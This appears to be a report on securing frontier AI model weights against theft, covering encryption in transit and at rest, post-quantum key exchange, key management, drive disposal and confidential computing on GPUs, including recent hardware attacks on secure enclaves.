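Engineers have sometimes left fast links unencrypted because encryption slowed transfers, but on current hardware it doesn't have to. Fang, Stitt and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Data Movement*, report about 84 Gbit/s with full TLS encryption on a 100 Gbit/s transcontinental link that a pharmaceutical company uses. In a 2018 trial, they moved a petabyte (1,000 TB) over a 5,000-mile loop in 29 hours. With encryption and checksums on, the transfer used 96 per cent of the capacity that the hardware allowed. Fang's company sells the transfer software used in both tests, so these results are best cases.

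Other measurements show how much depends on which part of the machine does the encrypting. In *The “other” FreeBSD optimizations used by Netflix to serve video at 800Gb/s*, Gallatin (2022) switched off one feature at a time on a Netflix video server. In *Extend XFRM core to allow full offload configuration*, Romanovsky (2022) tested IPsec on a 100 Gbit/s network card. In *First Demonstration of 200 Gbps Regime Line-Rate Quantum-Secure MACsec Optical Links*, Cano Aguilera, Rubio Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested MACsec on a 200 Gbit/s laboratory link.

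| Test | What did the encrypting | Speed (Gbit/s) | 2 TB at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLS, Gallatin | The web server program | 90 | 3 minutes |
| | The operating system's kernel | 240 | 67 seconds |
| | The network card | 375 | 43 seconds |
| IPsec, Romanovsky | Software on one CPU | 6 | 44 minutes |
| | Software on 32 CPUs | 91.8 | 2.9 minutes |
| | The network card, with 4 CPUs | 90.7 | 2.9 minutes |
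| MACsec, Cano Aguilera and colleagues | Software on the server | 5 to 13 | 20 to 53 minutes |
| | The network card | 196 | 82 seconds |

The Netflix figures are totals for many viewers at once, so a single file would probably transfer more slowly. In the slowest case, both encryption and extra copying of data inside the server reduced the speed. The MACsec result needed unusually large packets; with packets of about 1,000 bytes, the speed fell to 93.4 Gbit/s. Some of the MACsec researchers work for NVIDIA, which makes the network cards they used.

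Even so, encryption need not slow a transfer much. Romanovsky measured 93.1 Gbit/s without encryption on four CPUs, and less than 3 per cent below that with IPsec moved to the network card. Fang and colleagues argue that storage is usually slower than the network, so encryption may not delay the file at all. A developer whose encrypted link runs at 6 Gbit/s would do better to buy faster network cards than to send the weights unencrypted.

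### Where the file becomes readable again

Transfer encryption protects the file only between the machines that hold the session keys, and these may not be the storage servers at the two ends. Large services often put a load balancer in front of their servers to distribute incoming connections. The load balancer commonly holds the certificate, decrypts the traffic and passes it on. If the connection from there to the servers is unencrypted, a tap inside the building can capture all the traffic in readable form, much as the MUSCULAR surveillance program did on the links behind Google's front-end servers. Even if the load balancer encrypts the traffic again, the file still passes through its memory in readable form.

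Many companies also run an inspection proxy, which decrypts employees' outgoing connections to look for malware or leaked documents. The proxy can do this because the company has set its computers to trust certificates that the proxy issues. Inspection can help catch a thief, but an intruder who takes over the proxy can read every connection that passes through it. The simplest remedy in both cases is to connect the storage servers directly to each other, so that model transfers bypass the shared equipment.

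An IPsec tunnel leaves a similar gap. The gateway decrypts the traffic at the edge of the site, so the file crosses the internal network in plaintext unless it has another layer of encryption. A network diagram would correctly show an encrypted link between the two data centres, but a reader could easily overlook the unencrypted stretch inside the site.

Wrongly issued certificates are a problem because browsers and operating systems trust dozens of certificate authorities, and in general any of them can issue a certificate for any name. An attacker who tricks or breaks into one of them can get a certificate in the developer's name. To use it, the attacker must also be on the network path or be able to redirect traffic to their own machine. Mutual authentication limits the damage when the receiver fetches the file. With a false certificate for the sending machine, the attacker could deliver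 a fake model but couldn't collect the real one, because the real sender would still require the receiver's certificate. If the sender instead pushes the file to the receiver, a false certificate for the receiver is enough to collect the real model. Since the developer controls both machines, it can set them to accept only certificates from an authority it runs itself.

Anyone who steals the private key behind a genuine certificate can impersonate the machine it identifies until the developer notices and revokes the certificate. Stolen session keys expose at most one connection, but that connection may have carried the whole model. Keys can also leak through flaws in the software that uses them. *A Hybrid Post-Quantum Encryption Architecture with Self-Hosted Key Management* (2026) lists timing, power use and electromagnetic emissions as ways key material can leak even when the system's mathematics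 is sound.

No transfer encryption protects the weights if an intruder controls either endpoint, because the sending program reads them before encryption and the receiving program writes them out after decryption. The developer can narrow this gap by encrypting the file itself before the transfer and delivering the key separately. Load balancers, gateways and switches then handle only ciphertext, even if the TLS session ends early or is compromised. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes a model file format built for this purpose. Its threat model assumes that the adversary has full access to the file but not to the keys, and that the service distributing the keys is trustworthy. To read the weights, an intruder would then have to attack that service or the machine that runs the model.

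### Recording now and decrypting later

An eavesdropper who can't read a transfer today can record it and keep the recording. A large enough quantum computer running Shor's algorithm could later recover *a* from *A* and then compute the session keys. Forward secrecy doesn't prevent this, because the recording contains *A* and *B* even though the machines erased *a*. The weak point is the key exchange. AES-GCM with 256-bit keys is much less exposed, since the best known general quantum attack would still take about 2¹²⁸ steps.

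An attacker doesn't need a quantum computer to record an encrypted transfer, and 2 TB costs very little to store. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026) cites joint guidance in which CISA, the NSA and the US standards agency NIST warn that adversaries may already be collecting encrypted traffic from critical infrastructure. The guidance describes a plausible threat, not a confirmed case, and isn't specific to model weights.

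Mosca's equation, which the same paper uses, helps developers judge how urgent the problem is. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the years needed to upgrade the encryption, and *z* the years until a capable quantum computer exists. If *x + y > z*, some of the data sent before the upgrade is finished will become readable while it still matters. Suppose the upgrade takes one year and a quantum computer is eight years away. A developer whose model weights need protection for two years has time, because *x + y* is 3, but one whose weights need protection for ten years is already late, because the sum is 11.

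Estimates of *z* have been falling. Quantum Computing Report describes a Google paper from spring 2026 that showed a 20-fold reduction in the resources needed for an attack. According to *Cloudflare Joins Google* (2026), that paper and a 10,000-qubit design from the company Oratomic led Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, to set a 2029 deadline for its own upgrade, matching Google's. Cloudflare's *The White House's post-quantum executive order is an important milestone* describes a June 2026 order that gives US agencies until the end of 2030 to replace key exchange in their most sensitive systems and until the end of 2031 to replace signatures. These dates are precautions, not predictions of when a machine will arrive, but Cloudflare takes the 2031 date to mean that the US government sees a real chance of one around then.

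The value of *x* for model weights is harder to determine. Rivals and free open-weight models overtake most commercial models quickly, so a model recorded in 2026 and decrypted in 2033 might be worth little to a competitor. Early quantum computers will also be scarce and expensive. The Quantum Insider's *Cloudflare Accelerates Quantum-Security Push as New Research Shrinks Timeline* (2026) expects attackers to use their limited time on these machines for the targets with the highest return. A spy service might well prefer to decrypt old diplomatic messages rather than old weights.

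But some of a model's value outlasts its commercial lead. A model that can give real help with a biological weapon could still do so seven years later, although by then the thief may be able to download something equivalent. Secrets that a model has memorised from its training data can also stay sensitive for decades, and old weights might help an attacker find weaknesses in newer models built from them. Weights would also be an efficient target, because breaking one connection's key exchange could yield a complete model.

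The case for a short *x* seems stronger for an ordinary commercial model. For models with classified training data or dangerous specialist abilities, relying on a short *x* would be reckless. Cloudflare advises prompt action for data that will still be valuable in three to ten years. It considers the risk lower on private networks, where an adversary first has to get onto the network, but that gives little protection to a developer whose private link runs through a carrier's cable. Developers may not need to settle how short *x* is, because the upgrade costs so little.

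### Hybrid key exchange with ML-KEM

ML-KEM is a method of key exchange that NIST published as the standard FIPS 203 in 2024. It relies on a different mathematical problem from Diffie-Hellman, and nobody has found an efficient way to solve that problem, even with a quantum computer. In a TLS connection it works like this:

1. The connecting machine generates a new pair of keys and sends the public one.
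2. The other machine uses it to produce a random secret *K₂* and a sealed version of that secret, *c*, and sends back *c*.
3. The connecting machine recovers *K₂* from *c* with its private key.

In a hybrid exchange, the machines run X25519 alongside ML-KEM to get a second secret, *K₁*, and derive the session keys from both secrets. An eavesdropper then has to break both methods. This guards against quantum computers and against an undiscovered flaw in ML-KEM, which cryptographers have studied for far fewer years than X25519. Cloudflare Research's *Post-Quantum Key Agreement* lists X25519MLKEM768, which combines the two methods, as the recommended option for TLS 1.3. This combination adds about 2.3 kilobytes to the opening messages, which is negligible for a 2 TB file.

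By late October 2025, most of the human traffic reaching Cloudflare used post-quantum encryption, according to Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025). By June 2026, the share of browser traffic had passed two-thirds. TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) counted all requests in Cloudflare's data, including those from bots, and put the share at 57.3 per cent for July to September, up from 32.0 per cent a year earlier. The lower figure suggests that automated programs use post-quantum encryption less often than browsers do. This matters because models are usually transferred by a program, not a browser. These statistics cover only the connection between the visitor and Cloudflare. Cloudflare then decrypts the traffic and opens a separate connection to the customer's server, which may still use the older key exchange.

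IPsec is further behind in adopting post-quantum encryption. Cloudflare says manufacturers delayed the change by years by shipping their own incompatible methods. Cloudflare now offers hybrid ML-KEM for IPsec and, according to Cloudflare Radar's *Post-quantum encryption adoption from AS14466*, has confirmed that it works with Cisco and Fortinet equipment. CISA classes routers, firewalls and switches as products in which post-quantum encryption is not yet widely available.

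Many MACsec links use a key that staff install on both devices in advance, so there is no public key exchange for a quantum computer running Shor's algorithm to attack. But these links lack forward secrecy, so anyone who steals the installed key can decrypt traffic recorded earlier. Cano Aguilera and colleagues avoided this problem by generating the MACsec key through a hybrid exchange, though only in a laboratory.

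Support for ML-KEM doesn't guarantee that a connection uses it. Cloudflare warns that if a system still accepts the older exchange alone, an attacker who can intercept traffic could force the connection back to it. TLS 1.3 makes this hard today because the signed transcript includes the list of methods each machine offered, and the signature check fails if someone has changed the list. An attacker with a working quantum computer could forge the signature. Until such a computer exists, the more likely failure is an outdated program at one end, which makes both machines fall back to X25519 without an error message. Since the developer controls both machines, it can set them to refuse any connection without ML-KEM. A misconfigured transfer would then fail instead of sending data that someone could record and decrypt later.

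## Encrypting stored copies and controlling the keys

Transfer encryption ends when the receiving program writes the model file to disk. The file may stay in storage for years, so the developer should also encrypt the stored copy (encryption at rest). The difficulty is keeping the key where the servers that run the model can use it but a thief can't.

### A key for the file and a key for the key

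The usual method, envelope encryption, uses two keys. Software generates a random 32-byte data key *D* and encrypts the model file with it. A hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without revealing them, then encrypts *D* with a master key *M*:

- encrypted file = Enc(*D*, model file)
- wrapped key = Enc(*M*, *D*)

The software erases the readable copy of *D* and stores both results. Someone who copies them can't read the model without *M*, which never leaves the HSM in readable form.

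With a single key, the HSM would have to process the whole file. Even at 1 Gbit/s, which is faster than many HSMs run, a 2 TB model would take 4.4 hours. With envelope encryption, the HSM processes only a 32-byte data key. Each model and checkpoint can also have its own data key, so that a leaked key exposes only one file. DVDs lacked this protection. RAND cites their Content Scramble System, which was meant to prevent copying but became permanently useless when a decryption key was accidentally exposed. Discs that people already owned could not be re-encrypted.

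A program called a key service sits between the HSM and the rest of the network and controls which machines can get a data key. From SL2 upward, RAND requires a key management system and 256-bit encryption, while SL1 allows 128-bit encryption. The longer key adds little protection against today's thieves, because they already can't try every 128-bit key. SL2 also requires authentication before anyone can use a decryption key, which matters more because someone with permission to read the file can't read the model without that key.

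### Loading a model

If a server that answers users' requests restarts at 3 a.m., it needs the model again. A well-run system handles this without involving a person, but still makes several checks.

| Step | What the system checks | What it logs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The server signs in to the storage and key services with its own certificate | The developer's certificate authority issued the certificate and hasn't revoked it | The machine's name and address, and the time |
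| 2. The server downloads the encrypted file and the wrapped key | This machine may read this model's files | The files and the number of bytes sent |
| 3. The server sends the wrapped key to the key service and names the model it wants to load | The machine is approved for that model and, if the hardware supports attestation, is running approved software | The request and the decision, including refusals |
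| 4. The HSM decrypts the data key, and the key service returns it over an encrypted connection | The wrapped key is unaltered and belongs to the named model | The master key used and the machine that received the data key |
| 5. The server decrypts the file in memory | The file's authentication tags are correct, and its hash matches the one the developer signed | The hash, and whether loading succeeded |

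The name check in step 4 works because the HSM ties the model's name to the wrapped key when creating that key. An intruder with permission to load only a small test model therefore can't submit the flagship model's wrapped key under the test model's name.

Security staff learn more by comparing the logs than by reading any one alone. A download with no key request may be a backup job, or it may be a thief collecting encrypted files. A key release to a server that nobody restarted is more alarming, because someone may already have the readable model. An intruder would want to delete that entry, so RAND calls for a logging system that accepts new records but doesn't allow edits.

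After step 4, the key service can't take the data key back. Whoever controls the server can copy the key or the weights from memory, and revoking the machine's certificate only blocks its future requests. The HSM protects *M* from theft but uses it for every request the key service approves, so one badly written approval rule can expose a model without anyone tampering with the device.

### Which thief each kind of encryption stops

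In November 2022, four solid-state drives went missing from the software company SAP's data centre in Walldorf, Germany. An SAP employee bought one on eBay and found personal records of more than 100 colleagues on it, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Lost SSD from SAP data center found on eBay*. The site was supposedly secure, but nobody searched people as they left. Tech Newsday's *Missing SAP solid-state drive (SSD) disks found on eBay* (2023) adds that the drives were stolen from an unsecured building after someone moved them there, and that this was the fifth such loss from SAP's European data centres in two years. SAP did not know where the other three drives were.

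The buyer could read the records, so the drive evidently had no effective encryption. Any of the three common kinds would have protected the records, but they differ in how well they protect against other thieves.

| Kind of encryption | Where decryption happens | Stops someone who steals a drive? | Stops a cloud administrator? | Stops an intruder with a valid account? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk | In the drive or the operating system | Yes, if the key isn't stored with the drive | No, if the administrator can log in to the running machine | No |
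| Storage service | In the cloud provider's storage software | Yes | Only partly, and only if the customer controls the master key | No, if the account may read the file |
| File-level | In the program that loads the model | Yes | Yes on the storage servers, no on the server that runs the model | Yes, unless the account can also get the data key |

Encrypting every disk gives a model no cryptographic protection from an intruder using an employee's valid account, because the machine unlocks its disks at startup and keeps the keys in memory or in the drives' controllers. From then on, whenever a program requests a file, the system checks whether the account has permission to read it and, if so, decrypts it. The intruder's copying program has the employee's permissions, so it receives the unencrypted model just as the employee's own software would.

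Encryption by the storage service has the same weakness and also raises the question of who controls the master key, *M*. If the cloud provider does, a sufficiently senior administrator may be able to decrypt the file. If the customer does, the provider has to request each decryption, which the customer can refuse or at least see in a log. The provider's software still handles the readable file during a permitted request, however. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a law firm's note, describes draft NIST guidance that treats security as a shared responsibility when several customers use one AI data centre. The contract should state who holds the master key.

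RAND is stricter about cloud providers. From SL3 upward, it bars third-party services from accessing the weights and the developer from keeping weights or their keys on machines shared with other organisations. It suspects that standard cloud services can't provide the isolation it wants at SL4.

File-level encryption is the best of the three against a stolen account, but only if few accounts can obtain the key. The breach of LastPass, which stores customers' passwords, shows how an attacker can take over such an account. According to RAND, the attackers exploited a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after a patch came out. They recorded the employee's keystrokes and used the captured password to reach sensitive company material. If a single engineer's login can release a model's data key, the same attack would defeat file-level encryption.

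### Dual control and secret sharing

Dual control means that no one can complete a sensitive action alone. The key service approves routine loads automatically so that restarts don't have to wait for people, but changing its rules or creating another copy requires approval from more than one person. At SL3, RAND requires several people to approve each authorised copy of the full weights, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. Anthropic has a two-party rule for access to its weights.

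Two approvals give little protection if one attacker controls both employees' computers, because the attacker could propose a change overnight from one and approve it from the other. At SL4, RAND therefore adds a delay of at least 24 hours before changes to the code that handles the weights take effect, so that other people have time to see and block them.

The master key also needs a backup, because if the only HSM is destroyed, every model encrypted under *M* becomes unreadable. But anyone with a complete backup of *M* could decrypt all of them alone. Adi Shamir's 1979 scheme solves this by splitting the key into shares. To let any two of three holders rebuild the key, it encodes the key in a straight line and gives each holder one point on that line, since two points determine a line and one does not.

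Take a toy key *S* = 42 and do all the arithmetic modulo 101, keeping only remainders. The system picks a random slope, say 71, and computes *f(x) = 42 + 71x mod 101* for each holder:

- Holder 1 gets *f(1)* = 113 mod 101 = 12.
- Holder 2 gets *f(2)* = 184 mod 101 = 83.
- Holder 3 gets *f(3)* = 255 mod 101 = 53.

Holders 1 and 2 subtract their shares to find the slope, 83 − 12 = 71. They then subtract the slope from holder 1's share to get the value at *x* = 0, which is 12 − 71 = −59, or 42 modulo 101. Holders 2 and 3 find the same slope, since 53 − 83 = −30, which is 71 modulo 101. They subtract it twice from holder 2's share and get 83 − 142 = −59, which is again 42. The shares of holders 1 and 3 differ by 41, which is twice the slope modulo 101. Only a slope of 71 satisfies this, so they also get 42.

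Holder 1 alone knows only that the key plus the slope leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 101. Every key from 0 to 100 is still possible, each with exactly one matching slope, so the share reveals nothing about the key, no matter how powerful the holder's computer is. A real system uses a prime larger than 2²⁵⁶. To require *k* holders, it replaces the line with a polynomial of degree *k* − 1.

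Suppose a key is split into three shares, any two of which can rebuild it, and each share has a 5 per cent chance of being stolen in a year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least two shares is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single complete backup. The key can also still be recovered if one share is lost. The assumption of independence is doubtful, however, and splitting the key adds very little protection if all three holders keep their shares in the same office safe. Rebuilding the key puts it in one place again, so the holders should enter their shares directly into a new HSM and never into a laptop.

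Emergency access can undo these protections. Experts told RAND that even in heavily defended systems, a few people in operations, the legal department or law enforcement may have "break glass" access to every encryption key. Some of them are not technically minded and make easier targets than the engineers. SL5 forbids any alternative way to recover a key, such as a master password in the legal department's safe, so losing a key means losing the data. Few companies would accept that rule for something as expensive as a frontier model without spare key shares or a second HSM. These backups arguably comply if using them requires the same approvals as ordinary access.

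### Forgotten copies and key rotation

Extra copies of the encrypted file do little harm, but copies that programs and people make after decryption are dangerous. A server may cache the readable weights on its local disk to restart faster, a crash may write the contents of memory to a file, or a researcher may convert the model to another format and save the result on a workstation. A backup system can also copy the encrypted model and an exported key to the same tape, which removes the protection of storing them separately.

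RAND's examples of unguarded copies come from outside AI. A thief stole a laptop on which a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee had the personal data of 17.5 million people. Attackers got Uber user data from backups in a less secure test environment. In 2017, a Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB stick in the street. It held details of security patrols and the plans for protecting the Queen. Better protection of the main database would have made no difference in any of these cases.

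To find such copies, a developer needs an inventory that records each copy's location, model version, data key, owner and deletion date. The key service's log is a good starting point, since every release of a data key may have produced a plaintext copy. Staff can then search disks for files that aren't in the inventory. Searching by hash finds only exact copies, so it would miss a model whose weights had been rounded or converted to another format. Staff should also look for very large files and for the headers typical of model formats.

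At SL2, RAND accepts either regular searches of this kind or a mechanism that prevents improper copies. By SL3, the weights must exist only in a few centrally managed locations, where researchers can't simply make another copy. Prevention is better, because a search every Friday comes too late to stop someone who copies a file on Monday and steals the copy on Wednesday.

Key rotation, the regular replacement of keys, limits how long a stolen key stays useful. To replace the master key for 500 files of 2 TB each, the HSM only has to decrypt 500 data keys and encrypt them again under the new *M*, a total of 16,000 bytes. Replacing the data keys means re-encrypting the full petabyte of files, which takes more than nine days at 10 Gbit/s. Developers therefore tend to rotate master keys on a schedule and data keys only when they suspect a leak. Neither kind of rotation protects a file that a thief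 has already copied together with its data key.

### Retiring a drive

In 2020, researchers at the German security company G Data bought a used army laptop on eBay for €90 and found classified documents about the Ozelot mobile air defence system, including instructions for destroying it (DW, *Classified German military documents sold on eBay*, 2020). A drive holding model weights could similarly be sold with the weights still on it when a data centre's owner replaces old servers.

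The main US guidance on disposal is NIST Special Publication 800-88. Its current edition, Revision 2, is by Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, and replaced the 2014 edition in September 2025. Cyber Compliance Watch's *NIST SP 800-88* summarises its three methods:

- Clear overwrites the storage that users can reach, which defeats casual recovery.
- Purge uses stronger techniques, such as erasing the encryption key, to defeat a sophisticated laboratory.
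- Destroy makes the drive itself unusable, for example by shredding or burning it.

The notice for the draft edition of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025) defines sanitisation as making access to data infeasible "for a given level of effort", so the summary is wrong to say that it makes recovery infeasible "regardless of the effort applied". A developer has to decide who it is protecting the data from, because a method that stops an eBay buyer from recovering the data may not stop an intelligence agency.

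Clearing a solid-state drive by overwriting it is a poor choice because the drive's controller spreads data across memory cells and holds some cells in reserve, so old fragments can be missed. Erasing the encryption key, known as cryptographic erase, avoids this problem because the leftover fragments are encrypted, and it takes an instant regardless of the drive's size.

Cryptographic erase works only if the system encrypted everything before writing it and no copy of the key survives. Envelope encryption makes the second condition harder to meet. Deleting the wrapped key from the drive doesn't make the model unrecoverable if a backup still has the key, because the HSM can decrypt the backup's copy. Destroying *M* would prevent this, but it would also make every other model under *M* unreadable, so a developer that plans to retire models this way should give each one its own master key. According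 to NIST (2025), the new edition adds guidance on erasing keys and clarifies when an organisation may rely on keys managed outside the drive, as they are here.

For other techniques, Revision 2 refers readers to the IEEE 2883 standard, NSA specifications or a standard their organisation has approved. NIST's bulletin *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* says the focus has moved from hands-on wiping decisions to running a sanitisation programme for the whole organisation. This change suits model developers, whose most likely failure is leaving a drive off the list for wiping.

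Cached plaintext weights do not meet the first condition, since erasing a model's data key does nothing to a copy that was never encrypted with it. Disk encryption helps because it also covers caches and crash files, and staff can erase the disk's key as well. If a drive held a frontier model, the developer should erase the disk's key and then shred the drive, since a replacement costs almost nothing compared with the model.

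### Whether researchers need the file

Hundreds of people and thousands of automated jobs may use a model's weights every day. Requiring approval for each use slows research, but if the developer gives everyone standing permission, a thief can get the keys with almost any stolen account. Strict rules can also create new risks, because a researcher who has waited two days for access has a good reason to keep a private copy next time.

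RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. For SL3, the report allows up to 100 people to run their own code on the weights with limited output, up to 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 to copy them.

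Most work with a model doesn't require reading the file. Customers, safety testers and employees using the model to write code send and receive text, so only the server needs the data key. RAND suggests that researchers could fine-tune a model (further train a finished model) through two narrow functions while the weights stay on the server. One function accepts input in numerical form and returns the output of the model's last layer. The other accepts error signals for that layer and returns the corresponding signals for the input.

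These functions must actually limit what a caller can extract. A function that returns one weight at a time would, at a million calls a second, deliver a trillion-parameter model in under 12 days. RAND also warns about letting researchers choose any loss function, the formula that scores a model's errors during training, because an engineer could write one whose output reveals the weights. Anyone who can change the server's code can also make it save a plaintext copy. Much of the approval burden therefore shifts from people who use the model to the smaller group who maintain that code, where RAND wants at least two people to approve each update.

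The reply is convincing for inference and reasonable for much fine-tuning. It is weakest for debugging and for interpretability, the study of how a model works inside. RAND concedes that popular software for both gives full access to the weights and meets none of the restrictions it proposes. These researchers would need new tools or a computer in an isolated room, and either would slow them down. Even for the strictest security level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls for "productivity-optimised" data centre standards, which makes limiting the burden on researchers part of the design problem.

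A more ambitious approach is to put the whole model, not just its key, inside an HSM-like device. The device would run and fine-tune the model but have no function for reading out the weights, much as an HSM can sign with a key that no one can extract. RAND considers this far more robust than its other proposals, but in 2024 it knew of no working example. RAND's specification also requires a casing that meets level 6 of the FIPS 140-3 standard, which has only four levels. The harder problem is that a large model runs on many processors at once, so the devices would have to exchange data quickly without giving an intruder a way to collect the weights.

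## Taps inside the server, and confidential computing

A model can't run while its weights are encrypted, because the chips have to multiply by the actual numbers. Methods for computing directly on encrypted numbers exist, but they are far too slow for a large language model. A server that answers users' requests therefore holds a readable copy of the weights for as long as it runs, however well the developer encrypted the disk and the network connection.

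### Where the weights are readable

When a server loads a model, its main processor (CPU) decrypts the file into main memory. It then sends the weights over an internal connection called PCIe to the accelerators, which are specialised chips (usually GPUs) that do most of the arithmetic. Each accelerator keeps its share of the weights in its own memory until the server shuts down. Fast links between accelerators, such as NVIDIA's NVLink, mostly carry intermediate results, but one accelerator may also be able to use them to read another's memory.

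In an ordinary server, the weights stay in plaintext once the CPU decrypts them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists who could read them: the host's operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides a machine among several customers), another customer, or someone with physical access.

*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes two such thefts that researchers have demonstrated. An attack called Hermes rebuilt neural networks exactly from the traffic on the PCIe link. Another, TunnelS, copied an accelerator's memory through idle capacity on that link while the model kept running. At the speed Jain and colleagues measured, copying 48 GB takes about 45 seconds. The memory is the easier target for a patient thief, because the weights cross the PCIe link only at startup but may stay in memory for weeks.

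### How a server proves what it is running

Confidential computing aims to keep the weights unreadable to whoever operates the machine. The developer's software runs inside a protected virtual machine, and the CPU encrypts that machine's memory with a key the hypervisor never receives. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP, while an older Intel technology, SGX, protects individual programs. NVIDIA extends the protected area to its accelerators. Loading a model then works like this:

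1. The operator starts a virtual machine from software that the developer supplied. As the software loads, the CPU computes a hash of it, known as a measurement.
2. The accelerator starts in confidential mode and blocks outside access to the protected part of its memory.
3. The software in the virtual machine generates a new pair of keys. The CPU signs an attestation that contains the measurement, the version of its own firmware and a hash of the new public key. The accelerator signs a report about itself.
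4. The developer's key service traces both signatures back to the chip makers and compares the measurements with a list of approved software.
5. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the model's data key with the virtual machine's public key and sends it.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory and sends them to the accelerator over an encrypted link.

If the operator had added a line of code that saved the weights to disk, the measurement would differ and the key service would refuse the request. But an attestation identifies the software without showing that it is free of flaws. If the approved software includes a remote login or a debugging tool, anyone who gains control of that function can copy the weights from inside the protected environment. The developer should remove such functions before approving the software, which also makes it harder for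 its own employees to steal the weights.

### What current accelerators encrypt

| Where the weights are | Ordinary server | Confidential computing on NVIDIA hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Main memory | Plaintext | Encrypted |
| PCIe link to the accelerator | Plaintext | Encrypted |
| Accelerator memory | Plaintext | Closed to outsiders, but possibly plaintext |
| NVLink between accelerators | Plaintext | Plaintext on the Hopper generation, encrypted on Blackwell |
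| Inside the CPU and accelerator chips | Plaintext | Plaintext |

For systems with eight Hopper accelerators, NVIDIA offers a mode that gives one customer all eight and the four switches that connect them. The mode leaves traffic over the NVLink connections unencrypted to improve speed, so the data is protected only if nobody else can access those connections.

Sources disagree about whether the accelerator's own memory is encrypted. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Hopper's H100 leaves it unencrypted and that the newer Blackwell B100 encrypts it. But Jain and colleagues write that even on Blackwell the hardware only controls access, so the memory holds plaintext. Yin and Wang agree in *The Serialized Bridge* (2026). NVIDIA's release notes for a single-accelerator Blackwell mode, however, describe traffic to external video memory as encrypted, though this may apply only to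 some products.

Yin and Wang found that a B300, a Blackwell accelerator, multiplied matrices at almost the same speed in both modes. This doesn't show whether the accelerator encrypts its memory, because a fast enough encryption circuit wouldn't noticeably slow it down. A developer should ask NVIDIA about the exact product it plans to use and assume the memory is unencrypted if the answer is unclear. Even then, reading the memory chips directly would be difficult, since the largest accelerators have their memory in the same package as the processor, with no slot where an attacker could insert a device.

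*Tessera* (2026), a research design for small devices, would close this gap by keeping the weights encrypted in memory and decrypting them only inside the accelerator. Doing the same in a data centre takes much faster circuits. Yin and Wang measured memory traffic of about 3,000 GB per second on a B300, while Asad and Grunseid found that one CPU core can encrypt at most 13.9 GB per second.

According to StorageReview (2026), NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 is the first system to extend confidential computing across a whole rack. Jain and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's protection doesn't cover the network between racks, and that a single server without confidential computing breaks the protection of a model spread over many servers. Software can encrypt traffic between racks, for example with TLS, but it can't protect weights on a machine that lacks confidential computing hardware.

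Several customers can share the NVLink switches in a B300 server. Yin and Wang found that a customer can't yet use attestation to check the operator's software that controls those switches, or how it has routed the traffic. NVLink encryption should still keep misrouted data unreadable.

### What confidential computing costs in speed

| Work | Hardware | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Answering requests, well configured (Asad and Grunseid) | B200 | 1 to 3 per cent |
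| Answering requests, poorly configured (Asad and Grunseid) | B200 | 30 to 40 per cent |
| Training on eight accelerators (Asad and Grunseid) | B200 | 10 to 13 per cent |
| Matrix multiplication alone (Yin and Wang) | B300 | 0.2 per cent |
| Answering requests (Yin and Wang) | B300 | 13 to 27 per cent |

Nearly all of the slowdown from confidential computing comes from moving data and commands. The accelerator can't read the virtual machine's private memory, so software on the CPU first encrypts each transfer into a shared buffer. Each command to the accelerator also takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, the CPU sent 181 commands for each step of text generation, and confidential computing increased the time per step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When they bundled the commands into one, the time increased only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds.

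Loading a model also takes longer. In Yin and Wang's basic test on the B300, transfers to the accelerator slowed from 55 to 11 GB per second. At those rates, eight accelerators each loading 250 GB of a 2 TB model would take 22 seconds instead of 4.5. Software that isn't adapted to confidential mode makes loading much slower still. A 120-billion-parameter model took 287 seconds to load with the standard program and 8.4 seconds with one that Yin and Wang had adapted.

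The researchers in both studies work for companies with an interest in confidential computing, Confidential.ai and Phala, and Yin and Wang ran most of their B300 tests only once. Still, both teams found large performance losses with standard software and recovered most of them by changing it. A developer that can tune its own software should therefore expect a small performance loss when answering requests and a larger one when training. Neither study tested whether the protection keeps an attacker out.

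### TEE.fail, WireTap and Battering RAM

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that defeat the CPU's part of this protection. Each uses an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and its slot.

| Attack | Products affected | Equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Second-hand electronics | An attestation key, within 45 minutes |
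| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | A module costing under €50 | Access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from a protected AMD virtual machine |

The WireTap time comes from SC Media, and the cost of the Battering RAM module comes from KU Leuven, the Belgian university where some of its inventors work. Chuang, Seto and colleagues note in *TEE.fail* (2026) that earlier work put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the TEE.fail attack takes three minutes but also requires control of the operating system. A dishonest operator of the machine would already have that control.

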